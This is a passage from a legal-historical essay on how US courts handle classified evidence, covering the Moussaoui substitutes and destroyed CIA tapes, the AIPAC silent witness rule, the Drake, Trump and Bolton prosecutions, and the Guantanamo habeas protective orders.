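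Keller's case shows what a defendant loses when a report replaces a witness. Suppose the CIA is holding Paul, and a report of his interrogation reads, "Paul told the camera seller that the sale was fine." Keller's lawyer would want to ask which sale he meant, whether he had claimed to speak for the CIA, and whether he said it before the cameras left. Paul could answer in a minute, but the answers aren't in the report, so prosecutors can tell the jury that the sentence might mean almost anything.

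The reports were also incomplete, because interrogators passed on only what had value as foreign intelligence. A remark that cleared one defendant of one charge might have no such value and be left out. The majority thought it possible but unlikely that the reports omitted an important remark of this kind, and said it had no evidence that they did. Gregory replied that it was "a mystery" how such evidence could ever reach the court, since even the prosecutors saw only the finished reports. His argument was the stronger one. He would have barred the death penalty in the case.

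The majority's confidence in the interrogators was also questionable. Interrogators who badly want the truth can still use methods that produce false answers, since a frightened prisoner may say whatever he thinks they want to hear. Knowing how the interrogators worked would have helped the jury decide how much to trust the answers.

In one respect, though, the substitutes were better for Moussaoui than live witnesses. He could use every favorable sentence and leave out the rest, while a witness at a deposition might have refused to answer or incriminated him under cross-examination. Williams relied on this advantage to support the ruling. The advantage was substantial, but it was limited to statements that the interrogators had chosen to report.

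### The plea and the sentencing jury

The lawyers never finished preparing substitutes for a trial on Moussaoui's guilt. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case on March 21, 2005. Eight days later he told Brinkema that he wanted to plead guilty to every charge, and in April he did so against his lawyers' advice. He admitted that bin Laden had approved him to attack the White House, and he signed the statement of facts as the "20th Hijacker", which he later said was a bit of fun.

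A jury still had to decide in 2006 whether Moussaoui should be executed. It heard substituted statements from several al Qaeda prisoners, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks (Traxler 2010, *United States v. Moussaoui*). Much of this evidence incriminated Moussaoui. But Mohammed also said that he had intended Moussaoui for a second wave of attacks on the West Coast, and would not have used him in the first even if a hijacker had dropped out. He described Moussaoui as an unsuitable recruit who had trouble taking instructions, and said the plan for a second wave had ended with his arrest.

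Moussaoui had spent years trying to get this account before a jury, but he contradicted it when he testified. He said he was supposed to fly a fifth plane into the White House on September 11. He told the jurors that execution would be martyrdom and therefore a reward, and that they could save an American life by keeping him to exchange for a captured soldier.

The jurors found Moussaoui eligible for the death penalty but did not unanimously vote to impose it, and Brinkema sentenced him to life in prison without release. It is hard to say how much the substitutes contributed to this outcome. No juror found Moussaoui's testimony about the White House unreliable, and Traxler thought Moussaoui's own strategy "appears to have worked".

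Four days after the sentencing, Moussaoui tried to withdraw his plea, saying he now believed he could get a fair trial. Brinkema refused because the rules do not allow a defendant to withdraw a plea after sentencing. On appeal he argued that he had pleaded guilty without seeing evidence in his favor and that his lawyers could not discuss it with him. Traxler answered that Moussaoui had known the evidence existed, that the 2004 ruling had explained why it was helpful, and that he had chosen not to wait for the substitutes.

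SCOTUSblog's *9/11 conviction stands* said that the appeals judges had little difficulty with the handling of classified evidence, which had been an issue throughout the prosecution. This was largely because Moussaoui had pleaded guilty, so the judges did not have to decide whether a jury could fairly convict someone after hearing written substitutes in place of his main witnesses.

### The recordings

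By the time of that appeal, the courts had learned that some of what the CIA had told them about the interrogations was false. In May 2003, while considering the government's draft substitutes, Brinkema had asked whether anyone had recorded the interrogations. The CIA answered no in a declaration. In November 2005 she asked about other prisoners, and the CIA gave the same answer in a second declaration.

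On October 25, 2007, Rosenberg, Novak and Raskin (2007), writing for the U.S. Attorney's Office, told the judges that the CIA did have two videotapes and a short audiotape of one of the witnesses Moussaoui had wanted to question. In a passage reproduced in emptywheel's *Were the Ramzi bin al-Shibh Tapes Altered Like the Abu Zubaydah Tapes*, the prosecutors conceded that the first tape they learned of was "at odds with the statements in two CIA declarations". They said the videotapes did not mention Moussaoui or any details of the plot.

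That December the government disclosed that the CIA had destroyed hundreds of hours of videotape of another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in the fall of 2005. Moussaoui had asked for access to Abu Zubaydah before pleading guilty, but Brinkema had ruled that the defense had not shown the prisoner could give useful testimony. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2007) asked the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to preserve all remaining recordings of "enhanced interrogations".

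According to CBS News' *Did Feds Mislead On CIA Tape Knowledge?*, the lead prosecutor, Robert Spencer, may have heard about the destruction of the CIA tapes in early 2006, as the sentencing trial was starting. A colleague remembered telling him, but Spencer did not recall it. CBS News also reported that the CIA destroyed the tapes partly to protect the interrogators' identities, at a time when the Justice Department was debating whether their methods were legal. In February 2008 the CIA's director confirmed that the agency had used waterboarding, which simulates drowning, on three prisoners, including Zubaydah and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. The Fourth Circuit had approved substitutes on the understanding that interrogators obtained the statements using methods designed to elicit the truth. Its reasoning looks much weaker if those methods included waterboarding.

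Moussaoui asked the Fourth Circuit to send the case back to Brinkema to find out what recordings had existed and whether they might have affected his plea. The court refused. Traxler, Gregory and a third judge read the transcripts of the surviving tapes in private and found nothing that would have helped him. They noted that the CIA had destroyed the Zubaydah tapes after the plea, and that nothing indicated Zubaydah had favorable evidence to give. If the continuing investigation into the tapes turned up something new, Moussaoui could bring a separate challenge.

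The refusal is reasonable for the surviving tapes, since three judges had read what was on them. For Zubaydah, the courts had only Brinkema's earlier ruling, which she had based on written summaries of his interrogations. Tapes of those interrogations could have shown whether the summaries were complete.

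## The Rosen case: keeping evidence from the public but not the jury

In Moussaoui's case, the government offered jurors written statements because it would not produce the witnesses. When it prosecuted two lobbyists, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, it was willing to show the classified evidence to jurors but not to the public in the courtroom.

Rosen was the top foreign policy strategist at the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, and Weissman was its leading expert on Iran. In 2005 prosecutors charged them with conspiring to obtain national defense information from officials and pass it to colleagues, journalists and foreign diplomats. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the government had never before used the Espionage Act to prosecute private citizens over secrets they had heard in conversation. Prosecutors did not claim either man was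 a foreign agent. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon specialist on Iran accused of leaking to them, pleaded guilty.

The trial judge, T. S. Ellis, ruled in 2006 that national defense information includes only information that the government holds closely and that would damage national security if disclosed, so not all classified information qualifies. Because the case concerned mostly spoken disclosures, prosecutors also had to prove that Rosen and Weissman knew the information was of this kind, knew the recipients were not authorized to have it, knew they were breaking the law, and intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The defense planned to argue that much of the information was already public, so jurors would have to compare the alleged secrets with news reports, sometimes sentence by sentence.

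### Testimony in code

The government proposed an enlarged version of the silent witness rule, a method the Fourth Circuit had named in *United States v. Zettl* (1987). Under the proposal, the judge, jurors, lawyers and witness would all have complete copies of a secret document. The witness would point them to a page and line instead of reading the words aloud, and would say "Person X" or "Country A" instead of a name. The jurors would have a key to the codes that the public would not see. When a recording reached a secret passage, the jurors would hear it through headphones while the public heard static.

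Suppose prosecutors accuse a lobbyist of telling a reporter about line 4 of a secret cable, which reads, "Portugal has agreed to let American spy planes refuel in the Azores." A week earlier, a newspaper had reported that Portugal was about to agree. A government expert testifies that line 4 was a closely held secret. The defense lawyer hands him the article and asks whether paragraph 3 gives the same information. "No," says the expert. The lawyer asks what the difference is. "It's in the second and third words of line 4." The lawyer asks whether that difference would matter to Country A. "Yes, because of Activity B."

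In open court, the lawyer would point out that newspaper readers already expected Portugal to agree, and would ask what harm came from learning a week later that it had. The expert would have to describe some harm, and the jurors could decide whether to believe him. When the testimony is in code, the expert can say that a difference exists without explaining it, while some jurors are still looking for the line he is discussing.

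### The first refusal

Prosecutors wanted to handle nearly all the classified evidence this way, including the evidence the defense would use. Ellis rejected the plan in April 2007, in *United States of America v. Steven J. Rosen and Keith Weissman*, an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The plan covered even some news reports, and it would have kept the public from following testimony about seven of the nine alleged disclosures. The codes would also change from one alleged disclosure to another. In Ellis's example, Monaco might be Country A in one part of the trial and Country B in the next.

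Ellis held that CIPA did not authorize the plan, because a substitute under the Act goes to the jurors and the public in the same form. He also thought the plan would severely hamper the defense, and wrote that it tied the defendants "to a script written by the prosecution". He imagined a defendant trying to explain that he had heard a fact about Country X from Foreign Person C, and that the fact appeared at a certain line of an exhibit, "well, except for the last clause". Jurors might not work out such an answer in time to follow the next question.

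His other objection concerned the right to a public trial. The Supreme Court set the test in two 1984 decisions, *Press-Enterprise Co. v. Superior Court* and *Waller v. Georgia*. A judge may close part of a trial only to protect an overriding interest, and must close no more than that interest requires. The judge must also consider alternatives and record specific findings.

Prosecutors at first argued that their plan closed nothing, since the public could still sit in the courtroom. They later abandoned that argument, and Ellis observed that by that reasoning a trial would be "open" even if no spectator could understand it. Prosecutors also relied on the items' classified status without explaining what harm each would do if it became public, which was not enough under the Fourth Circuit's 1986 decision in *In re Washington Post*. A judge cannot declassify a document, but under these cases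 he must decide for himself whether keeping it secret justifies closing part of a trial.

Ellis contrasted the plan with the espionage trial of Ronald Pelton. The judge in that case read a classified affidavit about the danger of disclosure, then closed about five minutes of the trial to hide the target of continuing surveillance.

Ellis also doubted that the secrets needed such strict protection, since the government was willing to show them to jurors without clearances. But telling a dozen jurors a secret is much less risky than publishing it, and CIPA itself lets jurors see classified documents that remain classified. Ellis had a stronger objection to the government's remedy, an instruction forbidding jurors to repeat what they learned. The jurors had to decide whether the information was a closely held secret, and a judge who ordered them to keep it secret would seem to be telling them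 that it was.

The government had its own reason to be careful with this method, because overusing codes would have put a conviction at serious risk on appeal. The Fourth Circuit excused the mistake in Abu Ali's case as harmless error, but an appeals court cannot do that when a trial was wrongly closed to the public.

### Four conditions for using the method

The government came back with a much smaller request, and Ellis held eleven days of closed hearings between July and September 2007. In *United States v. Rosen*, his opinion of November 2007, he ruled that courts may use the silent witness rule if the government establishes that:

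1. there is an overriding reason to close part of the trial;
2. the closure is no broader than that reason requires;
3. no reasonable alternative exists, such as an ordinary CIPA substitute that the public can also see;
4. the defendants have substantially the same ability to defend themselves as they would if the evidence came out in public, without codes.

The first three come from the public trial cases, and the fourth adapts CIPA's test for substitutes. Ellis added the fourth because the silent witness rule makes lawyers and witnesses speak in code while the public stays in the room. In the closure cases, judges had sent the public out, so the lawyers could speak normally.

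The fourth condition is also the hardest to apply. A judge can assess a summary by comparing it with the original and asking whether the missing facts matter. But before allowing testimony in code, the judge has to predict how the questioning will go, whether jurors will be able to follow it, and whether an instruction can stop them from assuming that anything in code is a real secret.

The November opinion does not fit comfortably with the April one. In April Ellis had read CIPA's silence as forbidding judges to give jurors and the public different versions of a substitute. In November he held that the Act does not forbid the silent witness rule, because the rule is not a CIPA substitute but a separate form of partial closure, which judges may allow if it passes the constitutional test. That reasoning is defensible, but it means that CIPA, which Congress wrote to govern secrets at trial,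 does not address one of the most drastic ways of handling them.

*AIPAC Court Adopts Silent Witness Rule* (Aftergood, 2007) reported the decision as a new departure, and a law review comment, *The Muted Rise of the Silent Witness Rule in National Security Litigation*, called the case a victory for the method. The victory was small, since prosecutors had first asked to use the method for 36 documents and more than 18 minutes of recorded conversations, but their second request covered only one document and under seven minutes of recordings. As of the November opinion, Ellis had approved its use for four minutes and six seconds of more than four hours of recordings.

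The hearings also showed that the public might be able to work out what the codes were hiding. A judge can tell a witness to say "Country A" when discussing a document, but cannot make him testify in code about his own job. If he says under cross-examination that he works on policy toward Portugal, a reporter in the courtroom can probably guess which country the document concerns.

### The judge's own redactions

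Most of the classified evidence still had to go through the ordinary CIPA process. The defense had listed a lot of material, partly because its lawyers could not tell in advance what the government would call classified. By April 2007 the two sides were disputing substitutes for about 38 government documents, 22 recordings and 8 documents from public sources. The government also wanted its expert witnesses to read complete documents while the defense's experts worked from redacted copies.

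Ellis's reading of the Fourth Circuit's 2004 decision in Moussaoui's case helped the defense. In Richard Craig Smith's case, the same court had told judges to weigh secrecy against the defendant's need for the evidence. Ellis concluded from the Moussaoui decision that they should no longer do so.

In March 2008 he issued a sealed 278-page order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which collected the filings in the case. The order identified what the parties could disclose at trial, what they had to summarize and what would stay secret. The government appealed before trial, as CIPA allows. It also tried to appeal the 2006 rulings on intent and the decision limiting secret evidence, but the Fourth Circuit dismissed most of the appeal that June.

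The remaining dispute concerned two documents the defense wanted to use: an FBI report and a document describing a briefing that Israeli officials had given the United States about Palestinian arms smuggling. Prosecutors called both irrelevant, largely because they did not allege that Rosen or Weissman had ever seen them. They also objected to Ellis's edits. He had rejected some of the government's proposed redactions and devised substitutes himself, with suggestions from both sides.

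The Fourth Circuit upheld Ellis's rulings in February 2009. Gerstein (2009) reported in *Big Defense Win in Aipac Case, But Beware the Dreaded Footnote* that the judges doubted the relevance of the Israeli document but deferred to Ellis, who knew the case far better. In an opinion quoted by Courthouse News, Judge Robert King approved of Ellis's effort "to fashion a substitution that would protect the defendants' rights" without disclosing more than necessary.

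CIPA describes the judge as accepting or rejecting the government's proposed substitutes. If the judge can only reject them, the case may end as Fernandez did, with an objection from the Attorney General and a dismissal. If the judge edits the document instead, the case may still go to trial, but the judge has to guess what jurors will find persuasive.

### Why the government dropped the case

In a footnote that helped the prosecutors, the appeals court said it was "concerned" that Ellis's 2006 ruling might impose a burden of proof that the Espionage Act did not require. But it had no jurisdiction to review that ruling before trial, so the ruling remained in force.

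A week before the appeal decision, Ellis ordered J. William Leonard, the government's former senior official for classification policy, to testify for the defense. The defense expected Leonard to say that officials classified far too much, and that some of the information in the case might not have qualified for classification. Ellis had also authorized subpoenas for former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and other officials. The defense hoped to show that the United States regularly used AIPAC to pass unofficial messages to Israel, according to HeraldNet's *Feds dropping charges against pro-Israel lobbyists*.

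On May 1, 2009, prosecutors asked Ellis to dismiss the case. Dana Boente, the acting U.S. attorney, said that the intent requirements had made a conviction less likely and that any trial would inevitably disclose classified information. Secrecy News' *Govt Seeks Dismissal of AIPAC Case* (2009) quoted the motion, in which prosecutors said they had reassessed the case after facing "an unexpectedly higher evidentiary threshold".

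One can see this as CIPA working as Congress intended. The government learned before trial which secrets it would have to reveal, weighed that against its chances of winning and dropped the case. Ellis's first refusal was important because, if he had accepted codes for nearly everything, prosecutors could have used the secrets to seek a conviction without disclosing them to the public, and they would have had less reason to ask whether the case was worth pursuing.

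But the government took nearly four years to make that choice. AIPAC dismissed both men in 2005, and Weissman told The Washington Times that the case had been "hanging over me for five years". Prosecutors had known about the intent requirements since August 2006. Much of the time after that went to arguments over secrecy, including an appeal that took eleven months. CIPA allows early appeals about classified information but not about the meaning of the Espionage Act. The appeals court therefore spent those months on two documents and never decided what the Act means, which may have been the most important question.

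The prosecution was weak mainly because it tried to apply an old espionage law to conversations between lobbyists and officials, and I would not blame CIPA for that.

But the Act did delay the trial at which a jury could have tested that theory. Boente did not say which of his two reasons mattered more, so the dismissal is only partial evidence that the Act forced the government to drop the case.

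### Drake and the government's own exhibits

Prosecutors kept asking for the silent witness rule. In September 2011 the U.S. Department of Justice (2011) asked to use it for four exhibits in Jeffrey Sterling's leak case if the judge rejected its summaries. It had also requested the rule in Thomas Drake's case a few months earlier, as emptywheel's *The Government Asked to Use Silent Witness Rule in Thomas Drake Case* (2011) reported.

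Drake, the former NSA official, faced charges of unlawfully keeping classified information, which he had allegedly disclosed to a reporter, according to FAS's *A Tutorial on the Classified Information Procedures Act* (2010). The judge held several days of closed hearings on the evidence and ruled on substitutes in early June 2011. Days before the trial, prosecutors withdrew some of their exhibits and cut details from others because the NSA did not want to reveal information about its technology in open court. They then dropped all ten felony counts. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer, and received probation and community service.

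Much of the trouble in Rosen's case came from secrets that the defense wanted to use, whereas Drake's prosecutors had trouble with their own exhibits. To convict someone of keeping a secret document, prosecutors ordinarily have to show jurors the document and explain why it is dangerous, an explanation that an intelligence agency least wants to give in public. Drake's case ended about fourteen months after his indictment, much sooner than Rosen's, but only after the government had threatened him with decades in prison over documents it proved unwilling to discuss.

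### Trump and Bolton

In the Florida prosecution of Donald Trump, the court never decided what jurors could see. A grand jury indicted him in June 2023 for keeping national defense documents at his Mar-a-Lago estate after his first term. Judge Aileen Cannon scheduled the trial for May 20, 2024, and set a series of CIPA deadlines before it. She postponed several of these in November 2023. On May 7, 2024, she canceled the trial date without setting another, citing the number of unresolved pretrial questions, including some under CIPA.

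That July she dismissed the case, finding that the Justice Department had unlawfully appointed Jack Smith, the special counsel prosecuting it. The ruling did not concern classified evidence. The CIPA work contributed to the delay, but many other motions were also pending, and the public record does not show how soon the trial could have begun without the CIPA work. The government dropped its appeal against Trump after he won the 2024 election.

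John Bolton's case ended in a plea, as Law360's *Bolton To Plead Guilty In Classified Info Case* had reported it would. He admitted one of the 18 counts in his October 2025 indictment. In return for avoiding the risk of conviction on the other counts, he relieved the government of having to prove to a jury that his diary entries contained national defense information. Defendants and prosecutors make such bargains in ordinary cases too, so the plea alone does not show that secrecy decided the outcome. The dispute over public access arose at his sentencing, where news organizations cited *In re Washington Post*, the 1986 decision that Ellis had relied on in 2007.

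## The Guantanamo protective orders

CIPA applied to the Trump and Bolton cases because both men faced criminal charges. Most prisoners held at Guantanamo have never faced any, so the Act does not cover their habeas corpus cases. Federal trial judges in Washington wrote their own procedure in a series of orders, which they began issuing in 2004 and were still revising in 2025.

CIPA would have suited these cases poorly anyway. Under the Act, a government that refuses to reveal an important secret may lose its prosecution. In a habeas case, the prisoner is already locked up, so the equivalent penalty would be to release him, even though he might be dangerous. Delay also has a different effect, because the prisoner stays locked up while the two sides argue over documents.

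### Building a system without a statute

The first prisoners reached Guantanamo in January 2002, and the government argued that no American court could hear their cases. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Rasul v. Bush* (2004). Congress then tried twice to close the courts to the prisoners (*In Re*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2012). In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down the second attempt and held that the prisoners had a constitutional right to habeas corpus. Each prisoner was entitled to a "meaningful opportunity" to show that the government was holding him unlawfully.

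The Supreme Court left most of the practical questions to trial judges. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2009) described the task as balancing the government's "interest in protecting sources and methods of intelligence gathering" against a prisoner's need for evidence to challenge the case against him.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly had already dealt with lawyers' access to Guantanamo prisoners in 2004, in the case of Fawzi al Odah and other Kuwaitis. The government would let the prisoners meet lawyers only under its own rules. She refused to let officials listen to the meetings or read the lawyers' mail. She also held that a court with power to hear a habeas case could devise the procedures it needed, borrowing from existing ones.

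In November 2004, at the government's request, Judge Joyce Hens Green issued the first general protective order, which appears in Green (2004), *In Re Guantanamo Detainee Cases*. It gave lawyers with security clearances a place to read classified evidence and set rules for visiting clients. Lawyers had to explain in writing to the court security officer why they needed any information they requested.

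For a time the prisoners' cases went to the D.C. Circuit instead, under a law that let it review military tribunals' decisions to class them as enemy combatants. In *Bismullah v. Gates* (2007), the court presumed that a prisoner's lawyer had a need to know the classified information about the client's case. The government could still withhold "certain highly sensitive information" from the lawyer, but not from the judges.

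*Boumediene* sent the cases back to the trial court a year later. Judge Thomas Hogan, who coordinated most of them, replaced Green's order in September 2008. His order, *In Re Guantanamo Bay Detainee Litigation* (Hogan, 2008), kept most of her rules but no longer required cleared lawyers to give a written justification for each request.

A protective order controls how lawyers handle evidence but does not make the government produce any. Hogan set out what the government had to produce in a case management order in November 2008. It had to file a factual return, giving its reasons and evidence for holding the prisoner, and disclose reasonably available evidence that materially undermined its case. On request, it also had to supply the prisoner's own relevant statements and information about how interrogators had obtained them. If any of this was classified, the prisoner would get an adequate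 substitute and his cleared lawyer would get the original, unless the judge granted an exception.

The government objected to the amount of searching this might involve. In December Hogan amended the order to define "reasonably available" evidence as whatever government lawyers had reviewed while preparing the factual returns for all the prisoners, plus anything else they discovered during the litigation. This was broader than one prisoner's file. But a document could stay in an agency's files, however much it might help a prisoner, if no government lawyer asked for it.

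### A stricter order for the CIA's former prisoners

In 2006 the CIA moved fourteen men from its secret prisons to Guantanamo, including Majid Khan, a Pakistani who had gone to high school in Maryland. In its *Reply to Petitioner's Redacted Opposition to Respondents' Motion to Reconsider*, the government pressed for tighter rules for his case and a few others.

An unsigned draft from 2008, *Protective Order Pertaining to Certain Cases Involving Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information*, would have deleted the presumption that lawyers had a need to know. It would also have let the base commander suspend a lawyer's visits for a violation of the rules "or in other appropriate circumstances".

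On January 7, 2009, Hogan signed a different version, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Protective Order for Habeas Cases Involving Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2009). It required lawyers to hold a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. It left out the commander's open-ended power to suspend visits and kept the presumption that a lawyer had a need to know everything the government held about the client. As in *Bismullah*, the government could overcome the presumption by showing highly sensitive material to the judge alone. The government ordinarily had to tell the lawyer the same day that it had done so, but it did not have to say what the material contained.

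### When the lawyer must see the evidence

A lawyer with a need to know was not automatically entitled to a document, because the orders stated that they did not require the government to disclose classified information. The D.C. Circuit set the test for compelling disclosure in March 2009, in *Al Odah v. United States*, a later appeal involving the Kuwaiti prisoners. The government had blacked out parts of its classified filings before giving them to cleared lawyers, and the trial judge had ordered it to reveal those parts.

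The appeals court held that a judge could order this only after finding that:

1. the information was relevant and material, meaning that it was at least helpful to the prisoner's case;
2. the lawyer needed access to it for the judge to be able to review the detention meaningfully;
3. no alternative to disclosure, such as a summary, would serve as an effective substitute.

The trial judge had not made these findings, so the appeals court sent the case back.

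The first requirement came from *Yunis*, the hijacking case that set the usual test for withholding evidence under CIPA. The second reflects the fact that judges decide habeas cases without juries. A judge who has read the hidden passage may feel able to weigh it without a lawyer's help. The *Al Odah* test therefore shares the weakness of the private hearings under section 4 of CIPA and adds an obstacle for the prisoner's lawyer.

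### A lawyer's notes, from the cell to the court

In an invented case, the government says that Yusuf attended a training camp in Afghanistan in March 2001. His lawyer, who practices in Chicago, needs a clearance at the Secret level or higher because his case falls under the September 2008 order.

A detainee's lawyer signs a promise never to reveal classified information, a separate acknowledgment covering sensitive unclassified material, and an affirmation that she will follow the rules for visits. She must also state that, as far as she knows, nobody connected to terrorism is paying her. She can challenge the visiting rules in court but must obey them in the meantime. If she breaks the order, she may lose her clearance and be held in contempt or prosecuted.

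The military needs twenty days to process her travel to the base. Ordinarily, no more than two lawyers and an interpreter can attend a meeting. Guards may watch the meeting but not hear it. She and Yusuf may not discuss military operations, political events or other prisoners unless the subject directly relates to his case.

Yusuf tells her that he spent that March in Yemen, where a cousin photographed him at a wedding. She writes this down and, at the end of the meeting, gives her notes to an official, who seals them in front of her. The military then sends them as classified material. She cannot call the cousin about what Yusuf said until someone decides it is not classified.

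Back in the United States, the detainee's lawyer reads the government's classified evidence at the secure facility, a government-controlled site in the Washington area with safes and approved computers. The government pays for the facility, and the security officer sets its hours. The lawyer may take notes, but she must leave them there, along with any draft that might contain classified information. If she works in Chicago, she has to travel back to reread a classified report. The security officer must not reveal what she reads or says at the facility, except to report a violation or carry out duties under the protective order.

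Suppose the file contains a report from an informer who says he saw Yusuf at the camp on March 9. Yusuf's lawyer is not allowed to tell him about the report, because the information did not come from him. She can ask for permission, and officials will forward her request to the agency that classified the report. If the agency refuses, she can only ask Yusuf indirect questions about that month, as Ruth Keller's lawyer had to.

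The September 2008 order allows cleared lawyers in related Guantanamo cases to share classified information when they need it to represent their clients effectively. If an informer who accused one prisoner also accused three others, one of their lawyers may know that he later changed his story.

Under the 2009 order for the CIA's former prisoners, a prisoner's lawyer cannot ask other prisoners' lawyers about a report without permission from "appropriate officials". The officials must not refuse unreasonably, and she can complain to the judge if they do. But she has to know which lawyer to ask, and a lawyer who holds a useful document may not realize that she needs it.

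### Getting a filing onto the public record

If the lawyer wants to quote the informer's report in a motion, she delivers the motion and three copies to the security officer by 4 p.m. She marks the paragraphs she thinks are classified and posts a notice of the filing on the public docket. The security officer gives the motion to the judge and the government's lawyers and has the relevant agencies review it, as in a criminal case. If part of the motion is classified, the agencies and the officer prepare a redacted version for her to file publicly. If all of it is classified, the public sees only a notice with an unclassified version of the title.

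The 2008 order let lawyers file directly on the public docket when they saw no reason to think a document contained secrets. The order of January 7, 2009 also allowed this, but Hogan (2009), in *Khan et al v. Bush et al*, removed the option two days later. Every filing by a prisoner in those cases, except some routine requests, then had to go to the security officer first.

The orders set no deadline for the agencies to finish reviewing a prisoner's filing, and the government must publish its own redacted filings only "as soon as practicable". Judge Royce Lamberth, who handled several of the cases, wrote in 2012 that classification review among agencies "can stretch on for months".

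The orders also cover "protected" information, meaning unclassified information that a judge considers unsuitable for public filing. The government must show the information to the prisoner's lawyer and try to reach an agreement before asking the judge to protect it. In 2009 the government sought this protection for the unclassified factual returns as a group. News organizations objected, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied the request but left the government free to try again.

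The government succeeded with a narrower request in the case of Djamel Ameziane, an Algerian whom a government task force had approved for transfer out of Guantanamo. It asked to keep the approval out of the public record because publicity might complicate negotiations with other countries. The trial judge refused, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in 2010. The approval was favorable to Ameziane, who might have used it to win support for his release.

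### The privilege team

Yusuf's lawyer submits her note about the wedding to the privilege team, which consists of at least one Defense Department lawyer and at least one intelligence or law enforcement officer. None of them may take part in any proceeding involving her client, before or after joining the team. The team decides whether her notes contain classified information, and it also inspects mail between lawyers and prisoners.

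When a lawyer writes to a prisoner, the privilege team opens the envelope to check for physical contraband. The team then has two business days to forward the mail in a sealed envelope, which guards must deliver unopened. A prisoner's letter to his lawyer counts as classified until the team has reviewed it. Under the 2009 order, the team sends a copy of the letter to the secure facility electronically or by courier and keeps the original in a safe at Guantanamo.

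To get a note cleared, the lawyer writes a memorandum describing the information as precisely as she can. The team has seven business days to rule on material in English, fourteen if some is in another language, and twenty if it suspects a code. Yusuf's lawyer might therefore be able to call the cousin about a week after submitting the memorandum.

The team may not show her memorandum to interrogators or to officials working on any case involving Yusuf, with exceptions for danger. The team must promptly tell the base commander about anything that could reasonably be expected to cause immediate and substantial harm to national security, or that relates to imminent violence. The commander may pass the relevant parts to military, intelligence and law enforcement officials. This exception does not prevent the information from reaching the prisoner's interrogators through those officials.

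Lawyers must report what a client tells them about imminent violence or "future events that threaten national security". An honest lawyer would want to report a planned attack, but the second phrase could cover much more, so a cautious client may say less.

The 2009 order added a safeguard by requiring the team to get a lawyer's consent before consulting other agencies about her note. If she refuses, information that requires consultation stays classified. She must therefore sometimes choose between protecting her client's confidence and trying to get the information cleared.

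As written, the rules do reasonably well at keeping opposing lawyers from learning what prisoners tell their own lawyers. But the Defense Department runs the prison and supplies lawyers for the privilege team. Court security officers in criminal cases have a similar connection to the Justice Department, although they do not normally read the defense's account of what the client said.

### Why a prisoner's own words can be secret

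The executive order's first condition for classification is that the government own, control or have produced the information. A man's memory of his own life does not seem to meet that condition, but the government argued that some memories of prisoners the CIA had held contained government secrets. In 2006 a CIA official told a court that Majid Khan might know where the agency had held him, in what conditions and how it had interrogated him.

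Khan had no clearance and had never agreed to keep secret what the CIA had done to him. The 2009 order nevertheless required his lawyers to treat everything he told them as Top Secret and compartmented until somebody determined otherwise.

The rule had a security purpose. If a prisoner described a building or a guard's accent, a foreign intelligence service might work out which country had secretly hosted a CIA prison. But the rule also delayed public discussion of how the CIA had treated him, a subject the agency had other reasons to avoid.

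The CIA never held most of Guantanamo's prisoners, yet the general orders presumed as a precaution that their words were classified too. A lawyer might not realize that a prisoner had named a secret program or described the camp's layout in a way that could help somebody plan an attack. But the rule goes against the executive order's preference for leaving doubtful information unclassified. A temporary hold is easier to justify than a permanent one, though even a short hold can do harm when a witness is about to disappear.

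The orders allow a court or the privilege team to determine that a prisoner's words are not classified. This is probably not much of an exception to the rule that judges cannot overrule classification decisions, because the judges created the presumption of classification themselves and can lift it where no agency has actually classified the information.

The government also changed its view of what was secret. In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a long summary of its investigation into the CIA program. After changing the classification of some information about the program, the U.S. government filed its *Government Motion to Amend AE013DDD Second Amended Protective Order #1* (2015) in the military trial of the men accused over September 11. Prisoners could now describe much of their own treatment, though not where it had happened or who had taken part. In October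 2021 Khan told a military jury in open court how the CIA had tortured him, an account his lawyers would once have had to keep in a safe.

### The leaked files

In April 2011 WikiLeaks and several newspapers published military assessments of more than 700 current and former Guantanamo prisoners. The files set out the accusations against each man and often named the prisoners who had made them. The Justice Department told the prisoners' lawyers that the documents were still classified and had to be handled accordingly. Yusuf's lawyer therefore could not safely open his file on her office computer, even though it was publicly available online.

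The protective orders were less restrictive than this about public information. A lawyer could discuss information that was already public, as long as she did not reveal from inside knowledge whether it was classified or accurate. That limit is sensible, because a cleared lawyer who says that a leaked file is genuine tells the public something new, but she discloses nothing by silently reading a newspaper's website.

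The Justice Department partly accepted this in June 2011. It let the lawyers view the files on their own computers, but not download, save, print or circulate them. These restrictions made it hard to compare an informer's accusations across hundreds of documents.

### The military's memorandum

By 2012 many prisoners had lost their habeas cases or wanted to withdraw them and try again later. That summer the government announced that the court's protective order no longer governed lawyers' visits in such cases. Lawyers would instead have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the military. Two of the prisoners, Uthman Abdul Rahim Mohammed Uthman and Yasein Esmail, had lost their cases after full hearings. When their lawyer asked to visit them, the government refused to allow it unless he signed the memorandum.

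They and four other prisoners asked the court to intervene. The government replied that the memorandum was "essentially the same" as the court's order, and that judges should not manage a military prison when no case was pending. It said the prisoners could complain if the new arrangement did not work.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the memorandum with its own order. Under the order, lawyers were presumed to have a need to know and could return to their classified notes. The memorandum would have ended that presumption. Lawyers would have had to justify to the Defense Department any access to their own earlier work, which would have revealed some of their strategy to their opponent. The base commander would have had "final and unreviewable discretion" over disputes and could have put operational needs ahead of lawyers' visits. The government also planned to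 limit each prisoner to two lawyers and one interpreter, although the memorandum did not mention these limits.

Judge Lamberth rejected the memorandum in September 2012. He held that the court's order applied for as long as a prisoner could bring a habeas petition, even if he had none pending, because "access to the Court means nothing without access to counsel." Most of the prisoners spoke no English, and they could not follow changes in American law without help. The government conceded that a lawyer could be important to a prisoner deciding whether to file a new petition.

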